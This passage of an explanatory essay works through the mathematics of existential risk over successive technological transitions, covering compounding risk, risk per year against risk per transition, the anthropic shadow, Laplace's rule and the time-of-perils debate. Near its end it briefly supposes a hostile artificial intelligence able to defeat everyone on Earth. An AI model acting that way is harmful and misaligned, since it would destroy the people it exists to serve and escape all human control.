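| 3 | 97% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 11% |

If each transition carries a 20 per cent risk, the chance of surviving them all drops below one half at the fourth transition. With a 10 per cent risk it does so at the seventh, and with a 1 per cent risk at the sixty-ninth.

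Making one transition safer helps less when others follow. If there is only one transition, halving a 20 per cent risk raises the chance of survival from 80 to 90 per cent. If there are five, each with a 20 per cent risk, halving one of the risks raises the chance of surviving them all from 33 to 37 per cent, while halving all five raises it to 59 per cent. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* distinguishes relative reductions, which remove a fraction of a risk, from absolute reductions, which subtract percentage points. Halving the risk at one of the five transitions is a relative reduction of 50 per cent in that risk, but an absolute reduction of only about four points in the cumulative risk.

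Passing one transition can also change the danger of the next. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), discusses a future in which people first run copies of human minds on computers and later build artificial intelligence of a different design. The copies might make the later step safer, because they would be closer in ability to the new machines they must control. But this route has two transitions instead of one, so its effect on total risk is unclear.

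Suppose that building artificial intelligence directly carries a 20 per cent risk, and that copying minds first carries an 8 per cent risk. If the copies cut the later risk from artificial intelligence to 10 per cent, the chance of surviving both steps is 0.92 × 0.90, or 83 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the direct route. If they cut it only to 15 per cent, the chance falls to 78 per cent and the direct route is slightly safer.

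### An endless series

If every transition carries the same risk, however small, the chance of surviving an endless series is zero. Survival is possible only if the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

Logarithms show why, because they turn the product into a sum:

−ln S = −ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₂) − …

For any risk p up to 50 per cent, −ln(1 − p) lies between p and 1.4p, so the sum of the logarithms is finite exactly when the sum of the risks is finite. In that case S stays above zero, provided that no single transition is certain to be fatal. If the sums are infinite, S falls to zero.

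All four series below start with a risk of 20 per cent.

| How the risk changes | Survival after 3 | After 5 | After 10 | After infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 0 |
| 20% divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 … | 67% | 61% | 54% | 0 |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 55% | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| Halves each time | 68% | 66% | 65% | 65% |

The risks in the second row fall to 10 per cent, 6.7 per cent, 5 per cent and eventually towards zero, but their sum still grows without limit. The chance of survival therefore also falls towards zero, though very slowly. It is 34 per cent after a hundred transitions and about 5 per cent after a million. In the third row, the risks are higher at first and survival after ten transitions is much less likely, but some chance of surviving the whole series remains.

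If the risk halves with each transition, from 20 per cent to 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, the risks add up to 40 per cent. Most of the danger comes from the first three transitions.

Physical limits probably make the number of transitions finite. If energy use keeps pace with economic output, the Sun's total energy output could power five or six of Hanson's growth modes. The chance of surviving six transitions is 26 per cent if each carries a 20 per cent risk, and 53 per cent if each carries a 10 per cent risk. With so few transitions, the size of the first risks matters more than whether the sum of the risks would converge.

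### When nobody knows the risk

Suppose that transitions are either all harmless or all carry a 40 per cent risk, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. The average risk is 20 per cent, which would suggest a 33 per cent chance of surviving five transitions. But the correct method is to calculate survival for each possibility and then take the average:

½ × 1⁵ + ½ × 0.6⁵ = 0.5 + 0.039 ≈ 54 per cent

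The two answers differ because surviving one transition is evidence about the risk of the next. Humanity always survives the first transition if transitions are harmless, but only 60 per cent of the time if they are dangerous. If it survives, the probability that transitions are dangerous therefore falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent. The risk at the second transition is then 37.5 per cent of 40 per cent, or 15 per cent.

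| Transition | Probability beforehand that transitions are dangerous | Risk at this transition | Chance of surviving this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 15% | 68% |
| 3 | 26% | 11% | 61% |
| 4 | 18% | 7% | 56% |
| 5 | 11% | 5% | 54% |

Multiplying the chances of surviving each transition again gives 54 per cent, so the product formula still works. But the formula requires the risk of each transition given that humanity has survived the earlier ones, so using 20 per cent for all five was a mistake.

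The risk in the table falls even though nobody has made anything safer. A reader's comment on Anders Sandberg's 2017 essay *Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes a similar effect in medicine. If only some people are prone to a disease, the death rate from it may eventually fall because the most vulnerable have already died. The commenter wasn't sure whether this applies to the survival of whole populations. It does apply to our uncertainty about a single population, because survival makes the dangerous possibilities less likely. This reasoning is harder to apply to transitions that humanity has already survived, because only survivors can look back on them.

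The effect depends on the transitions' risks being related. If a separate coin toss decided whether each transition was harmless or carried a 40 per cent risk, surviving the first would not change the estimated risk of the second, and the chance of surviving all five would be 33 per cent after all. The risks of real transitions are probably partly shared. How well governments cooperate might affect all of them, while the danger of a particular weapon might affect only one.

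The chance of survival also depends on how probability is spread across the possible levels of risk. In the example, the chance of surviving an endless series is 50 per cent, because that is the probability that the risk is exactly zero. If every risk between 0 and 40 per cent is equally likely instead, the average risk is still 20 per cent, but the chance of survival is 40 per cent over five transitions and 23 per cent over ten. It keeps falling towards zero with more transitions, because the probability that the risk is exactly zero is now zero.

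Not knowing the number of transitions has a similar effect. If each carries a 20 per cent risk and there will be either one or ten, with equal probability, the chance of survival is the average of 80 and 11 per cent, or about 45 per cent. Using the average number of transitions, 5.5, would give only 29 per cent.

### Risk per year and risk per transition

Humanity could also perish between transitions. State risk accumulates with the time spent in a dangerous condition, whereas transition risk comes from making a change, however long the change takes. *State vs. step risk*, an article on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, traces the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but also lists an earlier mention by Nick Beckstead in 2013. An asteroid impact is a state risk because, unless people learn to deflect asteroids, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than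 by 2029.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe state risk with a hazard rate δ, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. The chance of surviving a period is

e^(−X)

where X is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. (They call X the cumulative risk, but it can exceed 1, so it is not the probability that this term usually means.) Survival forever is possible only if X stays finite. A constant hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, which they take from the economist Nicholas Stern as a rough figure for today, leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years and almost none of surviving ten thousand. If the rate instead fell by 1 per cent of itself every year, X would never exceed about 0.1, and the chance of surviving forever would be about 90 per cent.

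A commenter on *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected to assuming a constant risk because 10²⁰ people should be harder to wipe out than 10¹⁰. Sandberg models something like this. When his simulated populations grow exponentially, their risk of extinction falls exponentially, and many keep growing essentially forever. He adds that this result may not hold if disasters grow with the population or strike everywhere at once.

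Sandberg also pictures the two kinds of risk using a line that shows the chance of survival over time on a logarithmic scale. State risk makes the line slope downwards, and a higher hazard rate makes it steeper. Transition risk makes the line drop vertically. Moving the drop to an earlier or later date doesn't change where the line ends up, provided the size of the drop and the slopes stay the same.

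The probability of surviving both kinds of risk is e^(−X) multiplied by the product for the transitions. The table is based on the assumption of five transitions with a 10 per cent risk each and a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year.

| Time taken by the whole series | Survival of state risk | Survival of transition risk | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 37% | 59% | 22% |
| 100 years | 90% | 59% | 53% |
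| 10 years | 99% | 59% | 58% |

Acceleration removes most of the state risk because humanity spends less time exposed to it. It leaves the transition risk unchanged, so the overall chance of survival cannot rise above 59 per cent, however quickly the transitions follow one another.

### When speed changes the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this benefit of speed holds quite generally when the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If humanity moves through a given range of technology twice as fast, it spends half as long there, and that range contributes half as much to X. People living at the time might see the hazard rate rising sooner and conclude that the acceleration was dangerous, even though it had raised the chance of long-run survival.

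If growth stopped in this model, catastrophe would eventually follow, because the hazard rate would stay above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might then be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again. If this happened often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

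The result changes if safety improves with the calendar instead of with technology. Another of their examples has a hazard rate of

δ = A / (1 + t)²

where A is the level of technology and t is time. The denominator represents laws and safeguards that improve at their own pace. If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, X is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is about 14 per cent. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance is zero. Acceleration is fatal here because dangerous technology outruns the safeguards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner go on to argue that a richer society would choose stronger safeguards, which is an argument about whether risk will fall, not about how to add it up.

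Speed can affect transition risk as well. In their equation for it, the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time taken, so the total changes by a factor of

2^(ζ − 1)

When ζ = 1, the factor is 1 and speed does not affect the total risk. This matches the "Russian roulette" model of Charles Jones, in which every new technology carries its own risk whether or not others arrive at the same time. When ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total, perhaps because people have less time to test each technology before the next. When ζ is below 1, faster progress reduces the total. The 59 per cent in the table above is therefore the same at every speed only when ζ = 1. With transition risk, unlike state risk, stopping altogether is always safest.

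A transition may also be worth the risk if it ends a dangerous state. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette for the case of superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than people. He compares it instead to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building it at once, with a risk x of killing everyone, then raises their life expectancy if

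(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The calculation counts only people who already exist. A 97 per cent risk would also almost certainly prevent all future generations, whose interests Bostrom leaves for separate work.

Waiting helps if the transition becomes safer in the meantime. Bostrom cites a model by Binder in which the best time for the transition is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background state risk. Suppose that a transition now carries a 20 per cent risk, that this risk falls by a twentieth every year, and that success would end all state risk. With a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay is about 46 years, which raises the chance of survival from 80 to 94 per cent. With a state risk of 1 per cent a year, the best delay is only about four years and hardly raises the chance of survival.

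### Catastrophe by a finite date

Under hyperbolic growth, the difference between risk per year and risk per transition becomes extreme. If every tenfold rise in the growth rate counts as a transition, infinitely many transitions occur in the finite time before the singularity.

The table uses the earlier example of an economy that reaches its singularity after 100 years. It compares a 10 per cent risk at every transition with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year.

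| Time left | Transitions so far | Survival, 10% per transition | Survival, 0.1% per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 years | 1 | 90% | 91% |
| 1 year | 2 | 81% | 91% |
| 5 weeks | 3 | 73% | 90% |
| 53 minutes | 6 | 53% | 90% |
| 3 seconds | 9 | 39% | 90% |
| None | infinitely many | 0 | 90% |

A constant risk per transition makes catastrophe certain by the singularity in year 100. With a constant risk per year, catastrophe is still certain eventually, but not by any particular date, and the last year before the singularity is no more dangerous than any other. A constant risk per transition would also make catastrophe certain by a finite date if Hanson's growth modes followed one another endlessly.

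This example is not a forecast, because more than half of the risk falls within the last hour, long after the hyperbolic equation must have stopped describing a real economy. If growth follows Roodman's scale effect and stops when the economy uses the Sun's entire energy output, about seven tenfold rises are possible. If each rise carried a 10 per cent risk, humanity would have a 48 per cent chance of surviving all seven.

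We cannot convert the risk per transition into a risk per year without knowing how often transitions happen. If they are a thousand years apart, a 10 per cent risk at each is roughly 0.01 per cent a year. If they came once a week, the same risk would leave about a one in 240 chance of surviving a year.

### Partial losses

A transition can also do lasting damage without causing an existential catastrophe. For example, it might leave half of humanity permanently under an oppressive government or destroy irreplaceable resources. Setbacks from which humanity fully recovers don't count as lasting damage, since they leave its long-run potential almost intact.

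To include permanent losses, let v be the share of the remaining potential that survives a transition. It is 1 if nothing is lost, 0 after extinction and between 0 and 1 after a partial loss. If the outcomes of different transitions are independent, the expected share left after all of them is the product of the expected values of v.

Suppose each transition has a 10 per cent chance of ending in existential catastrophe, a 20 per cent chance of destroying half the remaining potential and a 70 per cent chance of doing no damage. The expected value of v is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1, or 0.8. The table compares this with two other cases that have the same expected value.

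| What each transition brings | Chance of surviving five | Expected potential left |
|---|---|---|
| A 20% chance of catastrophe | 33% | 33% |
| A 10% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of losing half | 59% | 33% |
| A certain loss of one fifth | 100% | 33% |

Someone who cares only about expected value would be indifferent between these futures, while someone who mainly wants to avoid extinction would strongly prefer the last. The chance of survival can therefore be a poor guide to how much value is at stake, and two people who agree about the second column may still disagree about how well the future is likely to go.

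Partial losses would hardly matter if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or about equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from Forethought, calls this view Dichotomy and questions it. The article treats Dichotomy as the main defence of Bostrom's rule that people should try above all to avoid existential catastrophe. If Dichotomy is false, someone trying to improve the long-run future would also have to consider how good the future would be if humanity survived.

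Small losses can also add up to a very large one. If every transition destroyed a fifth of the remaining potential, more than nine tenths of the original potential would be gone after eleven transitions, a loss similar to that from an existential catastrophe. Yet someone who estimated the risk of existential catastrophe separately for each transition might put it at zero every time, because no single loss would be large enough to count as one.

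## What past survival says about future risk

To calculate the chance of surviving a series of transitions, we need an estimate of the risk from each one. The historical record is one possible source. Humanity has been through two transitions, to farming and to industry, and survived both.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for judging the chance of success from a short run of trials. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

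(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After two successes in two trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 3/4 probability of surviving the next transition. If the emergence of language counts as an earlier transition, humanity has survived three, and the rule gives 4/5.

The rule assumes that every transition has the same chance of survival, q, and that every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. The chance of surviving two transitions is q², so having survived two makes high values of q more probable. The probability density of q becomes 3q², and the average value of q is 3/4. The chance of surviving k more transitions is 3/(3 + k), or 38 per cent for five and 23 per cent for ten.

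Much of this estimated risk comes from the starting assumption. If all values of q are equally likely, the risk starts at 50 per cent, and surviving two transitions only reduces it to 25 per cent. Other starting assumptions give very different answers.

| Starting assumption | Risk before any evidence | Risk after surviving two | Risk after surviving three | Chance of five more after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
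| All risks equally likely (Laplace) | 50% | 25% | 20% | 38% |
| Risks near 0 or 100% likelier than middling ones | 50% | 17% | 13% | 56% |
| As if humanity had already survived 8 others | 10% | 8.3% | 7.7% | 69% |
| As if humanity had already survived 98 others | 1% | 0.98% | 0.97% | 95% |

Humanity's survival of two transitions is weak evidence about whether the risk per transition is 10 per cent or 1 per cent. The chance of surviving both would have been 81 per cent at the higher risk and 98 per cent at the lower, so the record favours the lower risk by a factor of only 1.2. It is stronger evidence against very high risks, since a 90 per cent risk per transition would have left a 1 per cent chance of surviving both.

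*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) gives an example of how far a single observation can shift a probability under Laplace's assumption. A woman who has spent her life in a prison cell knows that she was born in Wales but knows nothing about the populations of countries. If she starts by treating every possible Welsh share of the combined population of Wales and the United States as equally likely, her birthplace raises the probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. Her reasoning is sound, but any real information about the two countries would outweigh it.

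### The anthropic shadow

It is also unclear whether past survival is evidence at all. If an earlier transition had ended humanity, nobody would be here to count it, so anyone counting past transitions will find only survivals. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) similarly point out that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far, however common cosmic disasters are.

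*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) calculates how large the resulting error could be. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a given million years, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Half of all possible histories then contain no eruption, 5 per cent contain an eruption that people survive, and 45 per cent contain one that kills everyone. Only 55 per cent of histories have survivors, and one in eleven of these includes an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times its frequency in the histories with survivors.

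If P is the chance of a disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, this factor is

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

Overconfidence in risk estimates based on past survival grows without limit as Q, the probability that humanity would survive the event, approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can give us no confidence in estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe. For example, nobody will find a crater from a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck the Earth in the last million years, because such an impact would have left nobody to look for it.

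They limit the argument to hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that are still uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Astronomers can partly avoid the problem by counting asteroids directly, but no comparable survey exists for transitions. If the argument applied to transitions in its extreme form, surviving two would be no evidence about the risk, and someone who began with Laplace's assumption would have to go back to estimating it at 50 per cent.

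### Why survival still counts as evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) agrees that survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. But people are also more likely to survive where disasters are rare, so their survival is evidence of a low rate. He argues these two effects cancel out.

Suppose eruptions are either frequent, with a 50 per cent chance in each period, or rare, with a 10 per cent chance. The two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving any eruption. One period then passes without an eruption.

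| What happens in one period | If eruptions are frequent | If eruptions are rare | Factor in favour of rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| People survive, with or without an eruption | 55% | 91% | 1.65 |
| No eruption, given that people survive | 91% | 99% | 1.09 |

Someone who takes survival for granted uses only the last row, whose factor of 1.09 barely changes the probability that eruptions are frequent, from 50 to 48 per cent. But survival itself favours rare eruptions by a factor of 1.65. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.8, as in the first row, and lowers the probability to 36 per cent. After ten quiet periods, the probability is 0.3 per cent if survival is counted as evidence, compared with 30 per cent if it is ignored.

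Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a planet without eruptions. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, so no selection effect distorts her estimate. Because she and a person on Earth know the same facts about eruptions, Thomas sees no reason why they should reach different conclusions.

Russian roulette shows why ignoring past survival is a mistake. A man picks one of two revolvers at random, knowing that one has a bullet in one of its six chambers and the other has bullets in five. He pulls the trigger, survives, and must spin the cylinder and play again. He has a 72 per cent chance of surviving the second round if he keeps the same revolver and only 28 per cent if he switches. If he ignored the fact that he had survived, he would have no reason to prefer either revolver.

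The dispute is not fully settled, because philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Brewer and colleagues describe two common principles. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses that made their own existence more likely. Under the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were drawn at random from some population of observers. In the eruption example, both principles give 36 per cent if every surviving history contains the same number of people.

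An anthropic shadow can still arise if there are many inhabited planets and people think of themselves as random draws from the survivors alone. Some planet will then have survivors at almost any rate of disaster, so being a survivor is little evidence about the rate. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of population does not affect the conclusions as long as the population is large enough for the question. A population of survivors looks too small for a question about the chance of survival. Thomas therefore has the better argument, and Laplace's 3/4 needs no correction for selection. The main weaknesses of that estimate are its starting assumption and the tiny number of trials.

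### Two hundred thousand years of natural hazards

Humanity has a much longer record of surviving asteroids, eruptions and disease. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that record to set an upper limit on the chance of extinction from natural causes. They didn't have to list the hazards or estimate the risk from each, so their limit also covers natural dangers nobody has identified.

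Their data are the ages of fossils. The oldest modern human remains from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, and a more primitive-looking fossil from Morocco is about 315,000. The genus Homo, which includes our extinct relatives, goes back about two million years. As with any constant state risk, the chance of surviving t years at a yearly extinction rate μ is

e^(−μt)

If the risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. At a very low rate, it would almost certainly have lasted that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore treat 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain upper limit. They also give a less cautious limit, the rate at which humanity would have had a one in ten chance of surviving that long.

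| Record of survival | Yearly rate that gives a 1 in 10 chance of survival | Yearly rate that gives a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (genus Homo) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Over a century, these limits range from about 0.7 per cent to about 1 in 8,700. They are not probabilities that the true rate is low, and someone with very strong independent evidence for a high rate could still believe the rate is high. The last row should also be read with care, because the genus survived even though most of its species died out.

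Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether observer selection could have misled them. Humans may have needed a long time to develop language, writing and science, in which case anyone able to date fossils would inevitably find a long history. They modelled this development in four ways: as a single chance event, an event that becomes more likely over time, a series of steps, and a process that takes a fixed time.

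When science depends on a single chance event, the correction never doubles the limits, even if science usually takes billions of years to appear. This is because the few species that develop science where extinction is frequent must do so unusually early. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million. The species that reach science will do so after about 1,000 years on average, so a history of 200,000 years is still evidence against frequent extinction.

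The fixed-time model is the exception. If science always took almost 200,000 years to develop, every species that developed it would have a history of that length, so the correction would remove the limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

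Thomas thinks that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need the correction. It takes as given that humans became observers and uses only the length of their history as further evidence. But a species must survive to become an observer, so the fact that humans did so is evidence too. When Thomas includes it, he recovers the original limits under all four models. He and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore largely agree on the numbers, but not on why selection changes them so little.

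Other evidence also fits the limits. The highest fossil estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species in a typical year, and the median human-like species lasted roughly 620,000 to 970,000 years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Comparisons with living species would be less useful because they exclude extinct ones, as *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) points out.

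### Dangers our ancestors did not face

The limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. We can't infer how dangerous nuclear weapons are from the two hundred thousand years that humans survived without them.

Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. By the same formula, humanity would have had a one in ten chance of surviving that period if the yearly extinction rate were about 1 in 35. The corresponding rate for natural hazards is 1 in 87,000. At 1 in 35 a year, humanity would have only about a 6 per cent chance of lasting another century. Survival since 1945 is therefore weak evidence against any yearly risk below that level.

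Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to show how easily a new risk could exceed their limits on natural risk. President John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit. The one in a thousand is an assumption, but it would have to be much smaller for the risk to fall within the natural range.

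Technology can also make old hazards worse. A disease that would once have stayed in one region can now travel by air, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The limits on natural risk are still useful in such cases. If a natural disease now had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have increased that risk at least 14 times, or 870 times if the tightest limit is right.

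People may respond to the dangers they create. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* notes that passing on knowledge could help people manage existential risks, but also lets them develop and spread dangerous technologies quickly. The fossil record cannot show which effect will be stronger.

### Was the take-off a fluke?

Roodman's fit to the last million years is more troubling because it implies a 97.8 per cent chance that growth would never take off, which would make our ancestors' survival unlikely.

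One of his explanations is selection, since only the lucky histories contain anyone to study growth. This explains how people could be in a very unlikely history, but it doesn't make the model more credible. By the reasoning in the eruption example, the take-off is evidence against a model that gave it a 2.2 per cent chance. The odds of a rival model that made the take-off certain, relative to this one, would rise by a factor of about 45, though a rival built afterwards to fit the known outcome would deserve less credit.

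Roodman's other explanation, that his model leaves out too much, is more convincing. When a real population of foragers shrinks, each survivor has more land and game, which helps the population recover. Roodman acknowledges that his model can't represent this adjustment between income and population, and that the omission seems to make it unrealistically unstable.

The starting population is also uncertain. Roodman assumes 125,000 people in one million BCE. Hanson used half a million for about 750,000 BCE, but Roodman noticed that the land area and population density behind that figure imply 9.65 million. With the fitted constants unchanged, about 190,000 people would have put output above the threshold below which the model's economy tends to decay.

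When Roodman starts his preferred fit in 10,000 BCE, the chance that the economy never takes off is less than one in a billion. This conflicts with the longer fit less than it seems to, because output had already grown 32-fold by then and the model's economies are most fragile when they are small. For the same reason, the 97.8 per cent, even if correct, is not an estimate of the danger today. The model also leaves out nuclear winter and other dangers that Roodman attributes to modernity.

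### Whether the transitions are alike

Laplace's rule treats past and future transitions as a reference class, a group of cases similar enough that some can be used to predict others. The transitions to farming and industry may not be similar enough to later ones, because neither seems to have threatened extinction while it was under way. Farming spread from region to region over thousands of years, and industry spread from Britain over generations. If a farming society collapsed, people elsewhere survived.

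If those two transitions were safe because they were slow and local, humanity would have survived them whether or not a fast, worldwide transition is dangerous. That survival should therefore barely change the estimated risk of such a transition. It is stronger evidence about the risk of a transition that spreads as gradually as the earlier ones did.

Choosing a larger reference class appears to make the future safer. The four upswings that François Meyer identified give 5/6 under Laplace's rule. Roodman mentions a list of seven major transitions in the history of life, which would give 8/9, and someone who counted fifty inventions would get 51/52. But the steps in a longer list are also smaller, and more of them lie ahead. After n successes, the rule gives a chance of

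(n + 1) / (2n + 1)

that the next n trials will all succeed as well. This is 60 per cent for two transitions, 53 per cent for seven and just over 50 per cent for fifty. Dividing history more finely does not make it much more reassuring.

A list of transitions taken from our own history also leaves out the species that died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. For those species, the spread of Homo sapiens was a transition they did not survive. This is ordinary survivorship bias, and including the other species in the list corrects it without any theory of observers.

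It is also unclear when humanity has survived a transition. Industry did not endanger the species while factories were spreading, but it later made nuclear weapons possible. If a transition includes the dangers it creates later, the industrial one isn't over. Farming is then the only completed success, and Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance of surviving the next transition. But farming made industry possible, so by the same logic the farming transition isn't over either. With no completed transitions, the rule gives 1/2, its value before any evidence.

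## Whether risk falls from one transition to the next

Suppose the next transition carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe. Humanity's chance of surviving five transitions is then 82 per cent if the risk halves each time, 59 per cent if it stays the same and 19 per cent if it rises by half each time. Humanity's survival of the transitions to farming and industry is little evidence about which pattern is right, so people argue mainly from ideas about what makes a society safe.

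### The time of perils

According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will become and remain very low if humanity survives this period. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils*, Thorstad traces the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that on many planets intelligent creatures discover science, which lets them save and take lives on a new scale. Some civilizations limit how they use this power and survive, while others perish.

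Sagan thought humanity's wisdom had not kept up with its power. If so, the danger comes from a gap that could close, and the next transition or two might be the riskiest. The philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have stressed that, in that case, the choices of people alive now could decide whether humanity has a long future.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that anyone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is high today can hope for a long future only if the risk later falls, because otherwise catastrophe is eventually certain. This is a reason to hope that the risk will fall, but it isn't evidence that it will.

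Thorstad sees a tension between the usual case for high risk and the expectation that risk will fall. People who believe risk is high generally blame new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain how people will learn to control technology faster than they make it more dangerous.

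### What survival is worth if risk stays high

Thorstad adapts a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show how much depends on a fall. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

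Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, with later risks unchanged, adds a tenth of a century's worth of value whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. At 20 per cent, the cut raises the chance of surviving the century by two percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries, this one and four more, so the gain is 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 centuries. At 2 per cent, the chance rises by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is the same. Removing this century's risk entirely would add no more than one century's worth of value. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century, forever, would add little more than half a century's worth if the risk started at 20 per cent.

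High risk does not make reducing risk more valuable unless the risk later falls. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that pessimism about risk threatens the common view that reducing risk has astronomical value.

A lasting fall in risk changes the result. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when risk is 20 per cent a century until the perilous period ends.

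| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 20 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

(Thorstad's text gives a later risk of 0.1 per cent for the figure of 160 centuries, but his table and formula require 0.01 per cent.) The value is large only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Ord estimates the risk from natural causes at one in 10,000 a century, which equals the 0.01 per cent in the last row. For the total risk to fall that low, people would have to eliminate nearly all the danger they create, or protect themselves from asteroids and volcanoes as well.

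Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people often overvalue safety work by considering cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period. Even a modest-sounding goal, such as a 50% chance of lasting a million centuries, requires an average risk below one in 1.4 million per century.

The simple model assumes that every century has the same value, but later centuries may contain more people or better lives. Suppose the risk is a constant 20 per cent per century, and this century's risk is cut by a tenth. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, the cut is worth half as much as the first century, compared with a tenth in the simple model. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the first century. Thorstad considers the second case optimistic, but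 exponential growth would eventually outpace both. If each century were worth over a quarter more than the last, which takes growth of only about 0.22 per cent a year, value would grow faster than the risk reduced it, and the expected value of the future would be infinite. Physical limits make such growth unlikely to continue forever, but it could last long enough to weaken his conclusion considerably.

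### Wiser institutions, other planets and protective technology

Ord compares humanity to a young person who may acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Humanity could acquire these without everyone becoming wiser, because institutions can have virtues that their members lack. Bostrom similarly suggests that an optimist might expect people to become less prejudiced and more used to thinking about global risks.

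Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how such changes would reduce risk by the huge factors in his table. On unity, he argues that a world government would represent at most twenty times as many people as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, so it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent a global catastrophe. Even if that made the risk twenty times smaller, it would fall only from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, the first row of the table.

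His calculation covers how much a government would care about safety, but having a single government might also remove some sources of danger. It would have no rival to fight a nuclear war with and no reason to rush a weapon into use. But it could become a permanent dictatorship, which would be an existential catastrophe.

Sagan's remedy was to settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. This works well against asteroids and volcanic eruptions, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. However, Ord puts total existential risk by 2100 at one in six, and natural hazards make up less than a thousandth of it. Thorstad doubts that an engineered disease or a hostile artificial intelligence able to defeat everyone on Earth would spare a colony on Mars.

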